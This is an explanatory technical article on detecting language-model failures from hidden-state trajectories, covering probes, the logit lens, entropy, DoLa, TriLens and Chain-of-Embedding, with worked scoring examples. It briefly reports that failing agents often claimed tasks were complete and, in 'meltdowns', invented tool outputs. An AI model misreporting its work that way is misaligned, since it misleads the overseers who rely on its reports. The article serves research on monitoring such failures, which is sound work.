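# Hidden-State Trajectories as Runtime Signals of Language Model Failure

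## What hidden-state trajectories are and how failure detectors are scored

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token, it computes a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and updates it layer by layer to predict the next token. The successive vectors form a path. Researchers have asked whether operators can use the shape of this path, measured while the model is running, to tell when an answer is false, the text is stuck in a loop, or an automated task is about to fail.

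### From a token to a prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks made of a stack of similar layers. A table first assigns each token a vector of fixed width, its embedding. In Llama-2 7B, a small model whose weights Meta released for download, the vector has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers. *Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?* (Duan, Yang and Tam, 2024) gives 5,120 numbers and 40 layers for the 13B version. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives 7,168 numbers and 61 layers for the larger of its two models. A token's *hidden state* at a given layer is the vector the model holds for that token after that layer.

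Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from the preceding tokens, and the feed-forward part then transforms each token's vector on its own. Both add their result to the vector, and neither overwrites it. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write the rule for layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

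The last hidden state is therefore the sum of the embedding and every update. This running sum is usually called the *residual stream*, a name that goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). According to *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), it has this name because each layer adds to its input.

After the final layer $L$ the model rescales the vector (the normalisation LN below) and multiplies it by an output matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result is one number per possible next token, its logit. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each by their total, so that they become probabilities:

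$$p(\text{next token}) = \operatorname{softmax}(W_U \, \mathrm{LN}(h_L))$$

DeepSeek-V4 converts the 7,168 numbers in its final hidden state into about 128,000 probabilities, one for each token in its vocabulary. The model picks one token, appends it to the text and starts again. The logit lens applies the same conversion to an earlier hidden state to see which token that layer would predict.

Some newer models no longer use the plain sum. DeepSeek-V4 keeps four parallel vectors per token instead of one. A learned matrix mixes the four between layers, and each layer works on a weighted combination of them. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) describes a design that replaces the fixed sum with a learned weighting of earlier outputs. In such models, researchers must choose which vector to record as "the hidden state after layer 20", and a distance between layers measured on a Llama model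 has no exact counterpart. Researchers have tested failure detectors almost entirely on models that use the plain sum, mainly Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma models.

### Two paths through the same computation

Hidden states form a grid, with layers along one side and tokens along the other, and one can walk through it in two directions.

A *layer trajectory* follows one token from the first layer to the last. Cherukuri and Varshney (2026), in *Hallucination Basins*, define it as the sequence $h^{0}, h^{1}, \ldots, h^{L}$, where $h^{0}$ is the embedding. Its length depends only on the architecture, so every token in Llama-2 7B has a trajectory of 33 points. Some researchers follow the average over all the tokens of an answer instead of a single token, which leaves the length unchanged.

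A *token trajectory* stays at one layer and follows the newest token as the model writes. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, call this path horizontal and the layer trajectory vertical. They also point out that every layer has its own weights, so the step from layer 5 to layer 6 is a different operation from the step from layer 25 to layer 26, whereas each new token goes through the same weights. Words such as "settling" and "oscillating" come from the study of systems that apply one rule repeatedly, so they fit the token trajectory fairly well. They describe a layer trajectory more loosely, since "settling" there means only that the last layers change the vector little.

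The token trajectory has no fixed length because the model keeps generating until it produces a token that ends the answer. Comparing an 80-token answer with a 900-token one therefore takes an extra step, such as averaging, cutting both to a window, or stretching one sequence to match the other. Length can also confound a result. In *CURA* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer, failed runs took 2.4 times as many steps on average as solved ones. Any quantity that accumulates along the path would separate those failures from the successes, whatever the shape of the path.

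### What the failures look like in text

*Hallucination* is fluent output that is false or that is not supported by the source given to the model. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes an open model that was asked three times for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. It answered "03-07" (3 July or 7 March), then 15 June, then 1 January, and all were wrong. Each reply looks like a fact, and only the disagreement between them shows that the model was guessing. A summary may add a true detail that its source lacks, or repeat an error that the source contains, so a detector of false statements does not necessarily detect unsupported ones, or vice versa.

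Degenerate repetition is far easier to see. The model repeats the same passage until something stops it. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that this was common in open reasoning models at low temperature, a setting that concentrates probability on the most likely tokens. Larger models looped less. Small models trained to imitate a larger one often looped even when the larger one rarely did. Since a few lines of code can detect a repeated string, a hidden-state signal is useful here only if it appears before the repetition starts.

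An agent is a language model that works in rounds, taking actions with tools and reading the results. It can fail conspicuously or quietly. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) describes a conspicuous "meltdown", in which behaviour that was coherent but wrong turns into looping, self-contradiction and invented tool outputs. Among capable agents, quiet failures may be more common than meltdowns. In CURA's main run, 64 of the 71 failures ended with a claim that the task was complete. A weaker 7B agent in the same study more often kept working until it used up its 100 steps.

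The text of a run can contain signs of a failure even when the run ends quietly. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a full reading of 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the written record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. For such runs, a careful reader of the transcript might do as well as any detector that uses the model's internal states.

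### The appeal of an internal signal, and its price

The clearest advantage of detecting failures from hidden states is low cost. Having a second language model check every exchange can double the bill, whereas the model already computes its hidden states in its forward pass, the single run through all the layers that produces each prediction. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained small classifiers on the hidden states of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and matched the accuracy of classifiers that prompt a full language model, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Their classifiers detected requests for help with cyberattacks, not hallucinations, but the same cost advantage applies to hallucination detectors. The advantage is smaller for measures that need several layers at once. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, timed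 a detector that uses one layer at 111 milliseconds and their own, which compares four layers, at 1.2 seconds. Both still need less computation than a method that has the model answer ten more times and checks whether the answers agree.

Hidden states can also signal failure early. The monitor in *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) uses the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model has produced any output. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran three small models (Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-1.7B) as agents in a crafting game and a simulated web shop. After the first round, scores based on visible behaviour were barely better than chance. Scores based on hidden states were generally already as good as the behavioural scores became two or three rounds later, although for the Llama model in the web shop they too became informative only after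 the second round.

All this requires *white-box access*, meaning access to the model's internal activations and not just its text. For this reason, *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends internal monitoring more for in-house teams than for external validators. Someone who can reach a model only through a company's programming interface must rely on the text, for instance by asking the model whether its own answer was right. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) tested this method and found that it worked moderately well on short trivia questions and less well on long answers.

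### Probes

A *probe* is a small classifier that turns hidden states into a score. The simplest kind, logistic regression, multiplies each number in the hidden state $h$ by a weight in $w$, adds the products and a constant $b$, and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1: $s = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$. To train the probe, a researcher collects hidden states from many answers, labels each answer right or wrong, and uses an optimiser to adjust $w$ and $b$ until the scores fit the labels. This does not change the monitored model. The researcher must choose which layer and token to use (the last token, say, or an average over the answer), and can also give the probe differences between layers, which makes it a probe of the path across layers. If a probe works, the hidden states contain information about the label, but the model may or may not use that information.

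### Scoring a detector

Suppose a detector scores ten answers, of which four are wrong and six are right. A higher score means a more suspect answer.

| Answers | Scores |
|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.3 |
| Right | 0.8, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 |

*AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores above a randomly chosen success, with ties counting half. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 on average for random scores. The four wrong and six right answers here form 4 × 6 = 24 pairs. The wrong answer at 0.9 scores above all six right ones, those at 0.7 and 0.6 score above five each, and the one at 0.3 scores above two and ties with a third. That makes 18.5 out of 24, an AUROC of 0.77.

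An alarm also needs a threshold. With the threshold at 0.45, the detector flags three wrong answers and two right ones. *Recall*, the share of failures it catches, is 3 out of 4, or 75%. The *false positive rate*, the share of healthy cases that set off the alarm, is 2 out of 6, or 33%. *Precision*, the share of alarms that are justified, is 3 out of 5, or 60%.

Precision depends on how common failure is. If the same detector is run on 10,000 answers of which only 100 are wrong, then at the same recall and false positive rate it catches 75 wrong answers and flags 3,300 right ones. About 2% of its alarms are correct, though its AUROC is still 0.77. Most published comparisons report AUROC, partly because it does not depend on the proportion of wrong answers. For the same reason, it does not show how an alarm would perform in a service where failures are rare.

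Terminology varies between papers. Ruan and colleagues use "recall" for the share of *successful* runs that their monitor does not flag, so their 90% recall target means a 10% false positive rate.

### Who wrote the answers

A score also depends on where the answers came from. Duan and colleagues gave Llama-2 models the question of what happens to people who eat watermelon seeds, followed in one input by "Nothing happens" and in another by "You grow watermelons in your stomach". They compared the hidden states at the end of each input. This is a test on *supplied answers*, which papers often call teacher-forced. Its advantage is that the question is identical, so any difference in the hidden states must come from the answer. But the model is processing a sentence that it might never have written. In *live generation*, which is what a runtime monitor faces, the monitored model writes the answer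 itself, and a person or another program labels it afterwards.

Detectors can score much higher on supplied answers than on answers the model writes itself. On HaluEval, a popular set of questions with supplied correct and false answers, Hussain and Kantarcioglu's four-layer probe reached an AUROC of 0.96 with Llama-3.3-70B. When the model wrote its own answers to the same questions, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.62. A comparison of the answers' wording, with no access to the model, scored 0.98 on the supplied answers. Some tests described as "teacher-forced" still count as live generation. Ruan and colleagues' test is one, because they use the term for replaying a log the agent itself wrote through the model to recover its hidden states.

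### What the path has to add

Besides wording, another simple explanation for a good score is that a single hidden state on the trajectory may already contain the signal. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) averaged the hidden states of factual answers and of hallucinated ones, then removed the single direction connecting the two averages. Detection fell to 0.499, averaged over three models and three datasets. A single hidden state therefore contains a simple, strong signal, though the movement between states may contain another. In *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, Alvarez and Baheri (2026) argue that hallucination is a property of the trajectory. Their detectors beat probe and entropy baselines on familiar data, but the performance of the version that could run without labels collapsed when the data changed.

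Task difficulty is harder to rule out, especially for signals that appear before the model has written anything, because only the prompt can have shaped them. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) tested a predictor that uses only how often each task fails and no information from the run in progress. Its AUROC was as high as 0.945 across runs of many different tasks, but exactly 0.500 between runs of the same task. A high score for a trajectory measure therefore shows little unless the measure separates failures from successes better than a single hidden state, the output text or task difficulty does.

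## Reading the prediction at each layer: the logit lens and entropy

The logit lens reads a next-token prediction from a hidden state, and entropy measures the uncertainty of that prediction as a single number. Repeating this after every layer gives a curve, which several detectors of wrong answers use as input. The last point on the curve is the uncertainty of the model's actual output, which takes almost no extra computation to obtain. The earlier points are worth computing only if they help find failures that the last one misses.

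### From a middle layer to a list of tokens

To apply the logit lens at layer 20 of a 32-layer model, one takes the hidden state after layer 20 and skips layers 21 to 32. The vector goes straight to the final normalisation, the output matrix and the softmax:

$$q_\ell = \operatorname{softmax}(W_U \, \mathrm{LN}(h_\ell))$$

At the last layer, $q_L$ is the model's real output. The calculation can work at earlier layers because every layer adds its update to the same running sum. The real output depends on $h_\ell$ plus all later updates, which the logit lens sets to zero. The technique dates from 2020. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that its inventor found that the readings from GPT-2 moved fairly steadily towards the final answer.

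*DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the right answer is Olympia, the capital of Washington State. The probability of "Olympia" climbs in the upper layers, while that of "Seattle", a plausible wrong answer, stays about the same from layer to layer.

### Entropy

Shannon entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability over the tokens $v$ in the vocabulary:

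$$H_\ell = -\sum_{v} q_\ell(v) \log_2 q_\ell(v)$$

The unit is the bit. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability. It is highest when all tokens are equally likely, which for the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama-3-8B's vocabulary means about 17 bits. Suppose that only four tokens are in play and that the lens gives these readings at three layers:

| Layer | Token A | Token B | Token C | Token D | Entropy |
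|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 2 bits |
| 20 | 70% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 1.36 bits |
| 32 | 97% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0.24 bits |

At layer 20, token A contributes −0.7 × log₂ 0.7 = 0.36 bits and the other three contribute 0.33 each.

Entropy depends only on the probabilities, not on which tokens they belong to. If token A is false, the entropy still falls from 2 bits to 0.24. A model that has learned a common misconception can assign it as much probability as a fact, and the error then can't be detected from low entropy at the output. High entropy is ambiguous too, because it also occurs when a correct answer has several equally good wordings. Semantic entropy addresses this by grouping answers by meaning. Entropy can also fall simply because the model is repeating itself.

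### Why early readings mislead, and the tuned lens

At early layers the plain lens often returns nonsense for reasons unrelated to the model's uncertainty. Belrose and colleagues identified two such reasons. One is that the updates the lens leaves out are not zero on average, so omitting them biases the reading towards some tokens and away from others. In GPT-Neo-2.7B they compared how often the lens favoured each token with how often the final layer did. At most layers the two distributions differed by 4 to 5 bits of Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. For comparison, the divergence between Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B was 0.0068 bits.

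The second reason is that layers encode information differently. Hidden states vary along directions that drift with depth, and a few dimensions with extreme values dominate some layers but not others. The output matrix fits only the last layer's encoding. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token was often the input token at more than half of the layers.

The *tuned lens* adds a correction for each layer, consisting of a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$:

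$$q_\ell^{\text{tuned}} = \operatorname{softmax}(W_U \, \mathrm{LN}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell))$$

Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimise the KL divergence between the reading and the model's own final output, while the model itself stays fixed. The training text has no true or false labels, so the correction is trained to predict what the model will output, whether right or wrong. Training all the corrections took under an hour on a machine with eight GPUs. A set trained on LLaMA-13B also worked on Vicuna-13B, a chat model derived from it.

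The correction matters for reading the tokens or comparing layers, but it seems to matter much less for a trained failure detector. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to predict wrong answers from either the plain or the corrected lens, using three Llama models and two sets of questions. The plain lens did slightly better in all six comparisons, by 0.001 to 0.028 in AUROC. One likely reason is that a classifier learns from its training data what entropy is normal at each layer, so a constant bias does little harm.

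### The layer at which a prediction settles

A prediction *settles* at the earliest layer from which the top token no longer changes. Belrose and colleagues call this layer the prediction depth. In the table above, the prediction settles at layer 20 if token A stays on top in every later layer.

*Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) measured the layer at which tokens settle in six models, including gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-8B. In five of them, most tokens settled near the final layer and a small share settled early. Entropy rose with depth and then fell, so the steady decline in the table is a simplification. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) uses a looser criterion, the layer after which the final token stays among the top few predictions.

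The layer at which a prediction settles depends heavily on the kind of token. When Chuang and colleagues had LLaMA-7B name the first Nigerian winner of the Nobel Prize, its predictions for words such as "was" and "the", and for words copied from the question, were stable from the middle layers on, while those for the name "Wole Soyinka" and the year 1986 were still changing in the last few layers. An answer full of names and dates will therefore tend to settle later on average than one made of common words, whether or not it is true.

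A second definition looks at the whole distribution instead of the top token. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, compute the Jensen-Shannon divergence between each layer's reading and the final output:

$$D_\ell = H\!\left(\tfrac{q_\ell + q_L}{2}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(q_\ell) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(q_L)$$

$D_\ell$ is zero when the two distributions are identical. A token settles at the first layer where $D_\ell$ is 0.5 or below. The two definitions can disagree. In the four-token example, $D_\ell$ is 0.46 bits at layer 10 and 0.11 at layer 20, so by this threshold the prediction has settled at layer 10, even though all four candidates are still tied there. Results from studies that use different definitions are therefore not directly comparable.

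### Whether wrong answers settle later

If models took more layers to settle on uncertain answers, late settling would be a warning sign. Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025) tested this in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* with five models: Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Vicuna-13B, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Mistral-Nemo-Instruct. They used eleven multiple-choice datasets covering school science (ARC, SciQ, QASC), reading comprehension (RACE, QuAIL, BoolQ), common sense (CommonsenseQA, HellaSwag), logical inference (ANLI, LogiQA) and general knowledge (MMLU). Each model generated its own answer, so this counts as live generation, but the answer was only one token, a letter. They used the tuned lens to track the probability of each letter through the layers.

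The probability of the chosen letter followed nearly the same path for right and wrong answers, jumping abruptly at about the same layers. The visible difference came after the jump, when the probability levelled off lower for wrong answers. This difference persists to the output, so it can be read there without the logit lens.

Kim and colleagues then correlated wrongness with settling depth across 85 combinations of model and dataset, with some datasets included in several versions. Wrong answers tended to settle slightly later. They state that 97% of the correlations were positive and 80% were below 0.3, but in their printed values, the shares are 95% (81 of 85) and 68% (58 of 85). The correlations range from −0.17 (Mistral-7B-Instruct on BoolQ) to 0.48 (the same model on SciQ).

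A correlation of 0.3 means that settling depth accounts for 9% of the variance in correctness. If right and wrong answers are equally common and their settling depths follow bell curves of equal width, this correlation corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.67. An alarm that caught half of the wrong answers would also flag about a quarter of the right ones. Settling depth is therefore too weak a signal for a monitor to use alone, although a classifier could use it as one input among several.

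Kim and colleagues suggest that the relation may strengthen as models become more competent, because the gap in settling depth was wider on datasets where a model was more accurate. This trend was statistically significant for only two of the five models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct. The two largest models, Vicuna-13B and Mistral-Nemo, showed no significant trend, which is evidence against the suggestion.

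This weak relation may reflect the difficulty of the question more than the correctness of the answer. Belrose and colleagues measured a question's difficulty by how late in training the model's answer stopped changing, and compared this with settling depth in Pythia 12B. With the tuned lens, the correlation was positive on all eleven tasks they list, ranging from 0.16 to 0.66. Predictions therefore tend to settle later on harder questions, which models also get wrong more often. Kim and colleagues had only one answer per question from each model, so they could not compare a model's right and wrong answers to the same question.

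In long reasoning texts, the relation can reverse. Chen and colleagues measured the share of tokens whose prediction settles only in the last 15% of layers, and found that a higher share went with more accurate answers. They tested gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B at three levels of reasoning effort each, a 70B Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and Qwen3-30B-Thinking, using competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. This share had an average correlation of 0.69 with accuracy, compared with 0.57 for low output entropy and 0.59 for shorter length.

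These correlations look far stronger than Kim and colleagues' mainly because Chen and colleagues correlated group averages. They sorted the responses into five groups by their share of late-settling tokens, and averaging within each group removes the scatter between individual responses. A better test is whether the measure can pick out good answers to the same question. For each problem, they sampled 48 responses, used the first 50 tokens of each to pick the half with the most late-settling tokens, and took a majority vote among that half. With gpt-oss-120B, this scored 94.7% on a 2025 mathematics competition, against 92.7% for a vote among all 48. The accuracy gain is small, but the method generated half as many tokens.

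The two studies measured different things. A single answer letter that settles late suggests a hard choice, but a long text with many late-settling tokens may contain more calculation and less filler. Chen and colleagues found that tokens after "+" and "=" settle late, while "and" and "is" settle early. A monitor therefore cannot treat all late settling as suspicious.

### DoLa

The idea that facts emerge in the upper layers led to an early and influential attempt to prevent hallucinations during decoding, the step in which the model picks each token. In DoLa (short for "decoding by contrasting layers"), Chuang and colleagues search a range of earlier layers for the one whose reading differs most from the final output, by Jensen-Shannon divergence. Call it layer $M$. Each candidate token $v$ then receives the score

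$$\log \frac{q_L(v)}{q_M(v)}$$

which favours tokens whose probability has grown. Suppose "Seattle" has 30% at both layers, while "Olympia" rises from 1% to 20%. The ratios are 1 and 20, so "Olympia" wins even though "Seattle" is more likely at the output. To keep out tokens that grew from almost nothing to very little, the method considers only those with at least a tenth of the top token's final probability.

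On LLaMA models from 7B to 65B, Chuang and colleagues reported gains of 12 to 17 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Later models have mostly not shown these gains. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested ten models and found that part of the original gain came from a scoring error. The original evaluation added up the log ratios without first converting them to probabilities, which can favour answers because of their length. On one TruthfulQA measure, LLaMA-7B's score rose from 0.41 to 0.64 with the original calculation, but only to 0.52 with the corrected one. Apart from LLaMA-7B and Pythia-6.9B, the models gained little or nothing, and Qwen2-72B's score fell from 0.63 to 0.46.

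Da Silva and colleagues also found a probable cause. In the models they examined, the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers stayed low and then rose sharply at the same layer, so there was little to contrast in the earlier layers. This agrees with the nearly identical paths that Kim and colleagues observed.

*A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026) reimplemented DoLa for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The best of seven settings scored 60% on 200 TruthfulQA questions, compared with 61% for ordinary decoding. Asking the model to reason before answering added 12 points. DoLa is now used mainly as a baseline. For example, *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) chooses the layer by attention patterns and reports gains equal to or larger than DoLa's.

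### TriLens

Settling depth reduces the whole curve to one number. *TriLens* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) keeps the entropy at every layer and uses a classifier to find the pattern. It takes three readings per layer: one of the attention part's update, one of the feed-forward part's update, and one of the residual stream after both. Attention carries information from the context, and the feed-forward part supplies much of what the model remembers from training. Yang and colleagues expected the two to conflict more often when an answer is wrong. The attention and feed-forward readings are not predictions in their own right, because neither update is a complete hidden state.

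For the 32-layer Llama-3-8B, this gives 96 numbers per answer, which a small neural network turns into a score. Yang and colleagues evaluated the method on Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, using up to 10,000 examples from each of four question-answering datasets. Half the answers were correct and half were hallucinated, and they held back a fifth of the examples for testing. HaluEval, HotpotQA and SQuAD 2.0 involve a source text or passage, while TriviaQA tests what the model learned in training.

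They compared TriLens with six other detectors. Two use only the model's output probabilities: perplexity, which measures how improbable the model finds the text, and output entropy normalised for length. One uses attention patterns. The other three are trained on internal states, and the strongest of them, ICR Probe, summarises how each layer updates the residual stream. TriLens had the highest AUROC in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, with scores from 0.81 to 0.94, and beat ICR Probe by 0.12 on average. The results for Llama-3-8B show where the improvement comes from:

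| Detector (AUROC, Llama-3-8B) | HaluEval | SQuAD 2.0 | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Length-normalised output entropy | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| ICR Probe | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Residual-stream entropy, best single layer | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Residual-stream entropy, all layers | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| TriLens, all three readings | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

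Separating the attention and feed-forward readings helped in every combination, by 0.04 on average. Classifiers trained on one dataset and tested on another still averaged 0.85, so the detector does not depend entirely on the quirks of its training dataset.

A runtime monitor would probably not achieve these scores. Yang and colleagues extracted the entropies in teacher-forced passes. The HaluEval and SQuAD 2.0 answers were supplied, since their labels come with the datasets. The paper doesn't specify who wrote the HotpotQA and TriviaQA answers, but its explanation of hallucination, in which "the forced context fixes the output on the wrong" token, also describes supplied answers. None of the six baselines uses only the answers' wording, which was enough to separate HaluEval's correct answers from its hallucinated ones almost perfectly in Hussain and Kantarcioglu's test.

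On HaluEval and SQuAD 2.0, the most informative single layers in Gemma-2-9B were the second and third of 42, with AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.75. By those layers the model has had little opportunity to check an answer against a source, which also suggests that the difference there reflects how the answers are written.

*What Intermediate Layers Know* (Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues, 2026) uses entropy traces from middle layers to flag jailbreak prompts, which try to get round a model's safety training. But its best measure fell from an average AUROC of 0.94 to 0.35 on Llama-3.1-8B when the harmless prompts resembled harmful ones.

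### What the middle layers add to the output

The TriLens comparison puts the output-entropy baseline at a disadvantage. The baseline is a single number used directly, while TriLens feeds 96 numbers to a network trained on thousands of labelled answers. Entropy's score also depends heavily on how it is computed. For Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, the best single layer in the table is the last one, where the lens reading is the model's output distribution. Entropy there scored 0.83 on TriviaQA, while the length-normalised version scored 0.59. The two versions are presumably computed over different tokens. On TriviaQA, adding the residual-stream entropy of the other 31 layers raised the score only from 0.83 to 0.85, and adding the separate attention and feed-forward readings raised it to 0.89. The other layers added much more on HaluEval and SQuAD 2.0, but those are the datasets where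 wording is most likely to be responsible for the gain.

Liu and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, Llama-2-7B and 13B, Gemma-2-9B, and Qwen2.5-3B and 7B on answers that the models wrote themselves, using TriviaQA and the multiple-choice questions of MMLU. GPT-4o judged the TriviaQA answers. At each layer they recorded the entropy, the rank and probability of the token the model eventually produced, and whether that token was among the most likely ones. A random forest, a classifier that averages many decision trees, reached AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 on TriviaQA and 0.71 to 0.94 on MMLU. The model's stated confidence in its answer usually did much worse, although it came within 0.01 of the random forest for Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA.

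The final layer's entropy and the probability it gave to the chosen token were the most important features in every model on TriviaQA, and the last five or so layers mattered more than the rest. Yet in all six models, classifiers that used only the layers before the final one had higher AUROCs than classifiers that used only the final layer. The middle layers therefore seem to add useful information in live generation. The comparison does not show how much of the advantage comes from depth, because the classifiers on the earlier layers also had many times more features, including those from the layers just below the output.

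*Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) measured an uncertainty score at each layer. The score separated hallucinated from correct answers most clearly at the final layer, with a similar but weaker separation several layers earlier. In that test, any advantage from reading the middle layers would therefore have to come from combining layers. Detecting a hallucination a few layers early helps little if a monitor only raises alarms, because the model finishes the remaining layers before it produces the next token.

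## Measuring the shape of the path through the layers

The logit lens turns each hidden state into a prediction. Other methods skip this conversion and measure how far the hidden state moves between layers, in which direction, and whether the pattern differs from normal. Most of these measures take very little computation. But a distance or an angle is not inherently related to whether an answer is correct, so evidence is needed that these measures respond to wrong answers and not to other properties of the text, such as its subject or length.

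### Chain-of-Embedding

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-Free LLM Self-Evaluation*, proposed a score that needs no labels, no training and no access to the output text. At each layer they average the hidden states of all the tokens in an answer, which gives the answer a single layer trajectory $h_0, h_1, \ldots, h_L$. Every step along it has a length and an angle:

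$$M(h_\ell, h_{\ell+1}) = \lVert h_{\ell+1} - h_\ell \rVert \qquad A(h_\ell, h_{\ell+1}) = \arccos \frac{h_\ell \cdot h_{\ell+1}}{\lVert h_\ell \rVert \, \lVert h_{\ell+1} \rVert}$$

Some trajectories start and end much farther apart than others. To make them comparable, the method divides each length and angle by the same quantity measured directly from the first state to the last. The CoE-R score is the average relative length minus the average relative angle:

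$$\text{CoE-R} = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1} \left( \frac{M(h_\ell, h_{\ell+1})}{M(h_0, h_L)} - \frac{A(h_\ell, h_{\ell+1})}{A(h_0, h_L)} \right)$$

A two-dimensional path from (1, 0) to (1, 2) and then to (0, 2) has steps of length 2 and 1, which add up to 3. The direct distance is √5, or about 2.24, so the length ratio is 1.34. The angles between successive states are 63.4° and 26.6°, which add up to the 90° between the first state and the last, so the angle ratio is 1. With two steps, the score is (1.34 − 1) / 2 = 0.17. The straight path from (1, 0) through (0.5, 1) to (0, 2) has a ratio of 1 for both length and angle, so it scores 0.

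The angle between two hidden states is measured at the origin, so it does not detect corners in the path. The first path turns 90° at (1, 2) but has the same angle term as the straight path. The angle term grows when the direction from the origin to the hidden state turns one way and then back. A path from (1, 0) through (−1, 1) to (0, 2) turns 135° one way and 45° back. Its length ratio is 1.63 and its angle ratio is 2, so it scores −0.18, even though it is the longest of the three paths.

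A variant called CoE-C treats each step as an arrow with length $M$ and heading $A$, adds up the arrows, and divides the length of the sum by the number of steps. It gives 1.43 for the path with the corner and 1.06 for the straight one. Arrows with different headings partly cancel, so CoE-C penalises turning that varies from step to step. Adding the same angle to every heading leaves the score unchanged. Wang and colleagues designed CoE-C to be less sensitive than CoE-R to a single abnormally long step.

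### Whether correct answers take a longer route

In Qwen2-7B, correct answers had longer relative paths and smaller relative angles than wrong ones. Wang and colleagues found this on four datasets, MATH (competition problems), TheoremQA (university-level theorems), MMLU (general knowledge) and Belebele (reading comprehension). They compare it to human thinking, in which deliberation takes a roundabout route and a snap judgement a direct one. This is only an analogy, and the longer relative paths could also have a simpler explanation. Relative length rises when the first and last states lie closer together, even if the steps between them stay the same.

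They then scored seven models: Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and 70B, Qwen1.5-7B, Qwen2-7B and 72B, and Mistral-7B. The models generated their own answers. The table gives the average AUROC over the seven models, with output entropy as a comparison.

| Domain | Output entropy | CoE-R | CoE-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (GSM8K, MATH) | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Reasoning (CommonsenseQA, TheoremQA) | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
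| Knowledge (MMLU) | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Understanding (Belebele) | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

The results were best on mathematics with the two largest models, where CoE-R reached 0.80 for Llama-3-70B and 0.84 for Qwen2-72B. Elsewhere the scores beat entropy but remained modest. These scores come from comparing answers to different questions, so question difficulty could account for part of the separation between correct and incorrect answers.

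With Qwen1.5-7B on mathematics, CoE-R scored 0.38, so it usually ranked wrong answers as more trustworthy than right ones. Path length alone scored 0.75 on the same answers, so the angle term presumably outweighed the length term. CoE-C did not have this problem and scored 0.77. An operator who used CoE-R without labels, as its designers intended, could not have noticed the reversal. Combining length and angle also adds little. For Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B, the better of the two combined scores beat the better of length and angle by at most 0.02, and length alone did best on mathematics with Llama-3-8B.

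Doing without training did help when the subject changed. Wang and colleagues compared their two CoE scores on Llama-3-8B with two hidden-state detectors trained on labelled factual errors. The trained detectors reached 0.75 and 0.83 on TruthfulQA, which is close to their training data, but only 0.44 to 0.51 on GSM8K, MATH and TheoremQA. The CoE scores stayed between 0.60 and 0.75 on all four datasets. They took about a millisecond to compute, compared with 12.6 seconds to generate the answer.

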